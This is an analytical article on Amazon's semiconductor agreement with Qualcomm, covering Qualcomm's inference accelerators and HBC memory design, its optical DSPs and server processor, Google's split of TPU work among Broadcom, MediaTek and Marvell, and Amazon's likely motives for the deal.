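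### How Google divides its TPU work

Google gives its partners different chips, whereas Amazon divided the work on a single chip for Trainium3. Broadcom works on the training version of Google's eighth-generation TPU, according to *Hyperscaler Custom Silicon Disclosures*, so MediaTek, a Taiwanese company best known for phone processors, presumably works on the inference version. The same page lists Marvell as a third TPU design partner since April 2026.

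Because Google's two partners work on separate chips, a delay at one doesn't have to delay the other's chip, and Google can compare their prices and performance before it assigns the next generation. But Google has to pay for two complete designs and divide its orders between them. Amazon's plan for two versions of Trainium4 is closer to Google's approach, except that Alchip would lead the layout of both, so trouble at Alchip could delay the whole generation.

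Google doesn't publish what it pays per chip, so outsiders can't tell how much the arrangement has saved. The arrangement has probably weakened Broadcom's power to set prices, since MediaTek and Marvell can now bid for work that Broadcom might once have expected to get.

The effect on Google's schedule is also uncertain. Liu (2026), in *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028*, reports that MediaTek faced rumors in the autumn that its second AI accelerator was late. Its managers insisted that the chip, made for a major customer that is almost certainly Google, would enter mass production in the first quarter of 2028. Analysts also asked how many good packages MediaTek was getting from EMIB, Intel's alternative to TSMC's CoWoS packaging. A buyer that moves some packaging to Intel depends less on TSMC but takes on the risks of a method that few large accelerators have used.

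MediaTek will also have a second accelerator customer from 2028, and *MediaTek's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) already lists AI accelerators among the main sources of the company's growth. As the business grows, Google will have to compete with other customers for MediaTek's engineers, as Amazon already shares Marvell's engineers with Google.

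## Why would Amazon buy chips from Qualcomm when it designs its own?

Amazon is probably paying Qualcomm to help finish and manufacture chips that Amazon has largely specified itself, and to supply parts for optical links. Neither company has confirmed this. Qualcomm is also developing a new server processor and an inference accelerator with an unusual memory design, but both will arrive too late to be the chips Qualcomm was already producing for Amazon in September 2026.

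### Low power and phone memory

Qualcomm's main argument to data center operators is that its chips use little power. It already designs phone processors that have to run on small batteries. Its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, thinks the main goal in AI will be to generate tokens with as little power as possible, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm CEO Amon*. Low power use matters to Amazon because AWS has more customer demand than its powered data centers can serve.

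In October 2025, Qualcomm announced two inference accelerators, the AI200 and the AI250. It planned to sell them as chips, cards and complete racks, and aimed to have them in hyperscalers' data centers from 2026 (South, 2025). The AI200 uses LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, instead of HBM, which is more expensive per gigabyte. Each card holds up to 768 gigabytes, more than five times as much as a Trainium3 chip.

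LPDDR is also much slower than HBM. Suppose an AI200 card could read 1 terabyte per second. Two cards would hold the 8-bit version of Ergo, Amazon's 1.1-trillion-parameter model, and have over 360 gigabytes left for KV caches. But the cards would have to read 55 gigabytes to generate each token, so a single user would get at most 36 tokens per second. That would be fast enough for summarizing documents overnight but slow for a programming agent.

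### A processor underneath its memory

The AI250 is Qualcomm's attempt to fix this weakness. It uses a design called high-bandwidth compute (HBC), which Qualcomm (2026) presented at its investor day in June 2026. In an HBM accelerator, data travels sideways between the processor and its memory through thousands of fine wires, and moving each bit uses energy. HBC places the accelerator's compute circuits directly underneath a stack of memory, so the data only has to travel up and down. The package also doesn't need the expensive silicon base that connects a processor to HBM.

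Qualcomm claims that HBC has six times the bandwidth per watt of an unnamed competitor's HBM design and 200 times the memory capacity per watt of SRAM. If both claims are true, a single chip could handle the large batches that suit HBM and the very fast decode that suits SRAM.

More efficient memory would help mainly by providing more bandwidth for the same power. As a rough calculation, if moving one bit out of HBM takes 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), reading 4.9 terabytes per second, as Trainium3 can, takes about 157 watts. Memory six times as efficient would take 26 watts, a modest saving for a chip that might draw 1,000. At 157 watts, though, it could read 29 terabytes per second, and decode for a few users would speed up almost in proportion. Qualcomm's claim of four to eight times the decode performance per watt, which Futurum notes is still unverified, is therefore plausible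 only when memory is the limit, and prefill would gain much less.

Heat could be a problem. A processor warms the memory stacked on top of it, and hot memory chips lose their contents faster, so they need refreshing more often. Tony Pialis, who runs Qualcomm's data center division, argues that HBC produces less heat overall because the data travels a shorter distance.

Qualcomm had no working HBC chip to show when it made these claims. By late July, it had sent the finished design to the foundry, a step called tape-out, according to LSEG's *Q3 2026 Qualcomm Inc Earnings Call* (2026). Amon said on that call many customers wanted to see working silicon before they decided. Qualcomm plans to launch the AI250 in mid-2027 and a successor, the AI300, in 2028.

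### A server processor, optical links and software

The Dragonfly C1000, Qualcomm's new server processor, is due in mid-2028. Qualcomm says the chip's cores will run at more than 5 gigahertz, over 30% faster than any competitor's. One version will run the programs that AI agents use, another will run ordinary cloud software, and a third will direct accelerators.

Qualcomm's connection technology is further along because it came from Alphawave, which already sold link circuits and custom chip design. Converge Digest's *Qualcomm completes Alphawave Semi deal* describes the purchase as a way for Qualcomm to compete in both businesses. In June, Qualcomm was already producing DSPs for 800-gigabit links and expected to start on the next generation by the end of the year. That generation has the lane speed that 1.6-terabit links need. Qualcomm's most advanced optical DSP, the CO400, can send data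 up to 12 miles (Deutscher, 2026, *Qualcomm inks AI chip, optical networking deal with Amazon*).

In July, Qualcomm also completed its purchase of Modular, whose software runs AI models on chips from different makers. Modular's president, Tim Davis, described the software as a portable alternative to Nvidia's. A new accelerator is hard to sell without such software, as Amazon learned with Trainium.

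### Qualcomm's record in servers

Qualcomm has tried to enter the server market before. In November 2017, it launched the Centriq 2400, a 48-core processor, but largely abandoned the business within about a year while cutting costs after a takeover attempt by Broadcom. In 2021, it paid $1.4 billion for Nuvia, a start-up that had set out to design server processors, but used Nuvia's technology in laptops first. The C1000 will bring that technology to servers about seven years after the purchase.

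AWS has also rented out Qualcomm chips before. In November 2023, it launched DL2q, a machine with eight of Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 inference cards. Each card had 16 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of about 137 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth rule limits a model with 7 billion one-byte parameters to at most 20 tokens per second on one card, compared with 117 on Amazon's own Inferentia2, which AWS had launched seven months earlier. The Qualcomm card's advantage was that it needed only 75 watts.

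AWS launched DL2q as a small service, with one size and two regions. It still shows that AWS will buy a Qualcomm inference chip while offering its own.

### Customers and targets

Qualcomm's first data center customer was HUMAIN, a Saudi AI company that operates data centers. In August 2026, Qualcomm announced that Adobe was moving AI workloads to HUMAIN's platform, which uses Qualcomm chips. So Qualcomm's accelerators have some commercial use, though on a far smaller scale than Amazon's.

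Meta's agreement to buy several generations of the C1000 is the clearest public commitment from a large technology company. Stanciuc gives 2028 as the starting date.

Microsoft's commitment is less definite. At the investor day, Pialis introduced Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, by saying he would explain how Microsoft would deploy HBC in its Azure cloud. In a recorded message, Nadella praised the design and looked forward to "building on that together", but he gave no order, quantity or date. Futurum nevertheless counts this as confirmation that Azure will use the chip.

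Qualcomm is aiming for $5 billion in data center revenue in fiscal 2027, and at least $1 billion of that should come from two hyperscalers that are buying custom chips, according to Futurum. Amon expects to reach the fiscal 2029 target of $15 billion through several generations of custom chips and growing sales of the HBC accelerators and the C1000. Much of that revenue therefore depends on products that customers could not yet test when Qualcomm set the target.

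### What was Qualcomm already making for Amazon?

Akash Palkhiwala, Qualcomm's chief financial officer, said on September 8 that the company was already in production for Amazon. Based on Qualcomm's schedule, several of its products cannot be the ones it is making for Amazon.

| Product | Qualcomm's schedule | Could it have been in production for Amazon in September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Custom chips for two hyperscalers | Wafer production under way by July 2026, revenue from the December quarter | Yes, the best match |
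| Optical DSPs | 800-gigabit parts in production, next generation by the end of 2026 | Yes |
| AI200 accelerator | Samples in fiscal 2026 | Possibly |
| AI250 accelerator with HBC | Mid-2027 | No |
| C1000 processor | Mid-2028 | No |

Amazon is probably one of the two custom-chip customers. Palkhiwala said revenue from Amazon would start in the December quarter, the same date he gave in July for both unnamed customers. Futurum also thinks the timing suggests AWS is one of them. Both customers had already placed purchase orders by July, so Amazon's orders may be part of the initial commitments that vested the first 3.75 million shares of its warrant.

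The agreement covers several generations of chips, and the first may not be typical of later ones. The phrase "server chip products" in the filing could cover an accelerator, a general-purpose processor or a networking chip. The press release more narrowly describes the custom silicon as joint work on AI inference.

#### A Qualcomm accelerator adapted for AWS

The press release fits this possibility fairly well. It credits Qualcomm with "power-efficient processing", and "customized" could mean an adapted product. AWS had also shown that it was willing to combine Trainium with another company's chip by using Cerebras for decode. Futurum thinks this arrangement created the kind of opening that Qualcomm designed HBC to fill.

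The timing is the main evidence against it, at least for the first product. Amazon would have had to choose the AI200, whose memory is better suited to capacity than to speed, or commit to HBC before seeing it work. In December, Amazon previewed its own decode chip as part of Trainium3SR, so an HBC accelerator would now have to beat both that chip and Cerebras.

An adapted HBC accelerator is more likely in a later generation. If HBC is nearly as fast as SRAM and holds much more data, AWS could run a large model on fewer chips, which would spend less time exchanging results. Amazon can wait for test results in 2027 before deciding.

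#### A chip that Amazon designs and Qualcomm helps build

Qualcomm is most likely helping Amazon build the chips already in production to Amazon's own specifications. Pialis told investors how custom projects work: "We take their specs and we help them build their chips." Qualcomm may write part of the logic design, divide a customer's design into chiplets, or increase the share of manufactured chips that work. This explanation also fits the warrant, which counts payments for manufacturing services.

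The speed of the two custom projects also suggests that the customers had probably done much of the design work before they hired Qualcomm. Pialis said that Qualcomm had won both projects in his first six months there, which began around December 2025. By late July, it had started wafer production for both. That is too little time to design an advanced chip from scratch. Alphawave may instead have worked on the designs before Qualcomm bought it, but Pialis listed Alphawave's older projects separately.

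Amazon could be using Qualcomm for the SRAM chip in Trainium3SR. The chip is for inference, no one has named its design partner, and Amazon previewed it in the quarter when Qualcomm expected its first revenue from Amazon. But the timing doesn't show that Qualcomm worked on the chip, and Amazon calls the chip its own. Qualcomm could just as well be making a different inference chip, or one of the networking chips that Annapurna designs for AWS servers.

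The main argument against this explanation is that Amazon already has Alchip and Marvell for such work. Analysts expect Alchip to lead the layout of Trainium4, and none of them gives Qualcomm a role in it. So Qualcomm is more likely to be working on a chip used alongside Trainium than on Trainium itself.

#### A server processor

The phrase "server chip products" would most naturally describe a processor like the C1000. Demand for such chips is high. Pialis said customers had bought all the available processors. Futurum reports that AWS puts 80% of the computing in AI agents on general-purpose processors, which run tools and coordinate the steps.

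But AWS designed its own Graviton5 for this work, and Futurum says it offers about 40% better price-performance than standard server processors from Intel and AMD. The C1000 would have to beat Graviton by enough to justify paying Qualcomm's margin. It will also arrive in 2028, nearly two years after Qualcomm began production for Amazon. The press release doesn't mention general-purpose processors. Amazon might buy some if it runs short of Graviton chips, but the C1000 is the weakest of the four candidates.

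#### Mainly optical links

Qualcomm's firmest promise in the press release is about optical links, which Amazon needs. Deutscher notes that Amazon agreed in June to buy billions of dollars' worth of hardware from the optical fiber maker Corning. AWS is also introducing a network called RNG, which arranges its fiber links in a partly random pattern to improve traffic flow.

But optical chips alone are unlikely to account for $60 billion. Suppose each of the 2.25 million accelerators AWS installs in a year needs four optical DSPs at $150 each. AWS would spend $1.35 billion a year, or $13.5 billion over ten years, even if it bought every one from Qualcomm. It won't, because Marvell already supplies AWS with these parts. Sales of optical chips could still be the steadiest part of the deal, since they don't depend on which accelerator Amazon chooses.

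### Does Amazon want to replace Nvidia?

Qualcomm has spent the past year pitching its chips to cloud companies that want alternatives to Nvidia, according to Reuters. Insider Monkey's headline, *Qualcomm’s AWS Deal Takes Aim at Nvidia, But Comes With Fine Print*, also presents the deal as a challenge to Nvidia. That fairly describes Qualcomm's aim, but Amazon may not share it.

Replacing Nvidia is probably not Amazon's main reason for buying from Qualcomm. AWS is still adding Nvidia processors by the million, and it has not publicly cut its Nvidia orders, rented out Qualcomm machines or run Bedrock models on them.

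Amazon may want Qualcomm's chips to replace some of Nvidia's. Rising Nvidia orders wouldn't rule this out, because Amazon is growing so quickly that it could give Qualcomm chips work that Nvidia's would otherwise have done and still buy more from Nvidia. But if Qualcomm is building an Amazon design, most of the credit for replacing Nvidia belongs to Annapurna, as it does for Trainium.

### Is it a way to get lower prices from other suppliers?

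A buyer looking for bargaining power would choose a new supplier that offers the same services as its existing ones and is eager enough to accept a low price. Qualcomm fits that description because its agreement covers much the same services as Marvell's, and it needs large customers to replace its lost business with Apple.

Palkhiwala said in July that gross margins on the custom chips would be "significantly lower" than the chip division's usual 48% to 50%, and that data center sales would reduce the division's overall margin by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The division's revenue is about $9 billion a quarter. If he meant the reduction for all of fiscal 2027, when data center revenue should be about $5 billion, the margin on that revenue would be roughly 35%. If he meant only the December quarter, with about $650 million in data center revenue, it would be closer to 25%. These estimates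 combine several customers and products, but they suggest hyperscalers are getting favorable prices.

The next sign that the Qualcomm deal has given Amazon more bargaining power would be an existing partner cutting its prices or losing work to Qualcomm. Neither has happened publicly, and Amazon's contracts are private, so a price cut might never become known. Amazon has made suppliers compete against each other before, as it did with Marvell and Alchip over Trainium3. Bargaining power is therefore a likely benefit of the deal, though Amazon could have gained some of it just by asking Qualcomm for a bid.

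### Does Amazon need more engineers and factory capacity?

AWS had a backlog of $496 billion in signed but undelivered business when the deal became public. Duprey (2026), in *Amazon Just Handed Qualcomm a Slice of AWS's AI Buildout*, argues that the pressure to deliver it led Amazon to bring in Qualcomm. If he is right, Amazon would want a partner with spare engineers and a strong position at the foundries, and would pay it for manufacturing as well as for finished products.

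Qualcomm has both design capacity and wafer supply. Amon told investors in June that the company completes more than 75 chip designs a year, over 30 of them on advanced processes. It buys about 2.5 million wafers a year, including more than a million on leading processes. About 65 chips of the largest practical size fit on one wafer. If 45 of them work, Amazon's yearly volume of roughly 1.25 million Trainium chips would need about 28,000 wafers, less than 3% of Qualcomm's leading-process supply.

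Qualcomm's phone business is also shrinking. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated Qualcomm's fiscal 2026 revenue from Apple at about $7.5 billion, which Palkhiwala called fair. Palkhiwala expects that revenue to fall below about $2 billion in fiscal 2027. In July, Rasgon asked whether Qualcomm was "starving Apple" to send the silicon elsewhere. Palkhiwala rejected that description but said limited supply partly explained the faster decline, according to LSEG.

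Qualcomm cut its supply to Apple, which suggests it had no wafers to spare. Amon said in July that every part of the supply chain was running at full capacity, and in November he still blamed supply for limiting sales. Qualcomm can decide which customers get its wafers, but it can't quickly get many more. Wafers reserved for one manufacturing process may also be unusable for a chip made on another.

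Qualcomm's strongest supply position is in wafers. Phone chips don't use HBM or the advanced packaging that connects it, so Qualcomm has much less experience buying either. Qualcomm would be most useful to Amazon for a chip that needs neither, such as an SRAM chip, a networking chip or eventually an HBC accelerator. For Trainium, Qualcomm's large wafer supply would solve only one of Amazon's shortages.

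This motive has the best evidence of the possible ones, especially because Qualcomm appears to have put two chips into production within months of winning them.

### Is Qualcomm a backup for Annapurna?

A delay to Trainium4, which is due in the second half of 2027, would be costly for Amazon. A second supplier could protect Amazon, but only if its chip did similar work, arrived at about the same time, and had software ready to run the same models.

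No known Qualcomm product meets those conditions. The AI250 comes earlier than Trainium4, but Qualcomm designed it for inference, while Trainium4 also has to train models. Software that Amazon has tuned for Trainium would need a lot of work to run well on Qualcomm's chip. Modular's tools might reduce that work, but AWS has not announced that it will use them. Qualcomm is also new to large accelerators and could easily deliver later than Annapurna.

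Qualcomm makes more sense as a backup for decode alone. The deal is now less convincing as a sign of a gap in Amazon's own line, because Trainium3SR suggests that Amazon was well advanced with its own decode chip when it signed with Qualcomm. That interpretation was reasonable in September, when Amazon had publicly relied on Cerebras for decode, and Futurum's description of an opening for HBC comes close to it.

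Amazon may still have a gap in 2028 and later if SRAM proves too small or too expensive for the largest models. It could then choose among its own next chip, Cerebras and HBC. Its contract with Qualcomm would help it move quickly, but Amazon has not announced any such plan.

### Is Amazon after the shares?

The share warrant doesn't explain why Amazon went to Qualcomm. Most of Amazon's gain from it depends on large purchases and a rising share price. If Amazon had mainly wanted the shares, it would have asked for terms that paid off even if it bought little and Qualcomm's stock stayed flat. Amazon has taken similar warrants from other suppliers, so this one looks like part of its normal way of buying. It may influence close decisions between suppliers in later years, as Futurum also suggests.

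### Can Qualcomm deliver?

Analysts are more confident about what the deal means for Qualcomm than about what Qualcomm will do for Amazon. Futurum calls it the strongest sign yet that Qualcomm's data center plan is heading in the right direction, and Insider Monkey ranks it among the company's strongest endorsements. Duprey is more cautious, saying the main question is whether Qualcomm can deliver before its opportunity passes.

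The danger is smaller for the custom chips than for HBC. Qualcomm has made phone processors in enormous numbers for years, and Amon says it sometimes begins mass production before it has tested the first chips. That experience is useful when the customer supplies most of the design. For HBC, Qualcomm must get a new memory structure, a large accelerator and its software to work together, and the only performance figures so far come from Qualcomm itself. Amon has acknowledged that investors want more proof from a newcomer.

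Futurum points out that Qualcomm also has a conflict of interest that Marvell and Broadcom avoid, because it helps cloud companies with their own chips while selling accelerators that compete with those chips. To get the most from Qualcomm's engineers, Annapurna would have to show them its plans early, including what it expects its chips to do in two or three years. Those plans would be useful to Qualcomm, which hopes to sell HBC accelerators to Microsoft. Amazon can limit the risk by handing over designs only when they are nearly finished, as it may have done with the first chip, but it would then get less help with the architecture.
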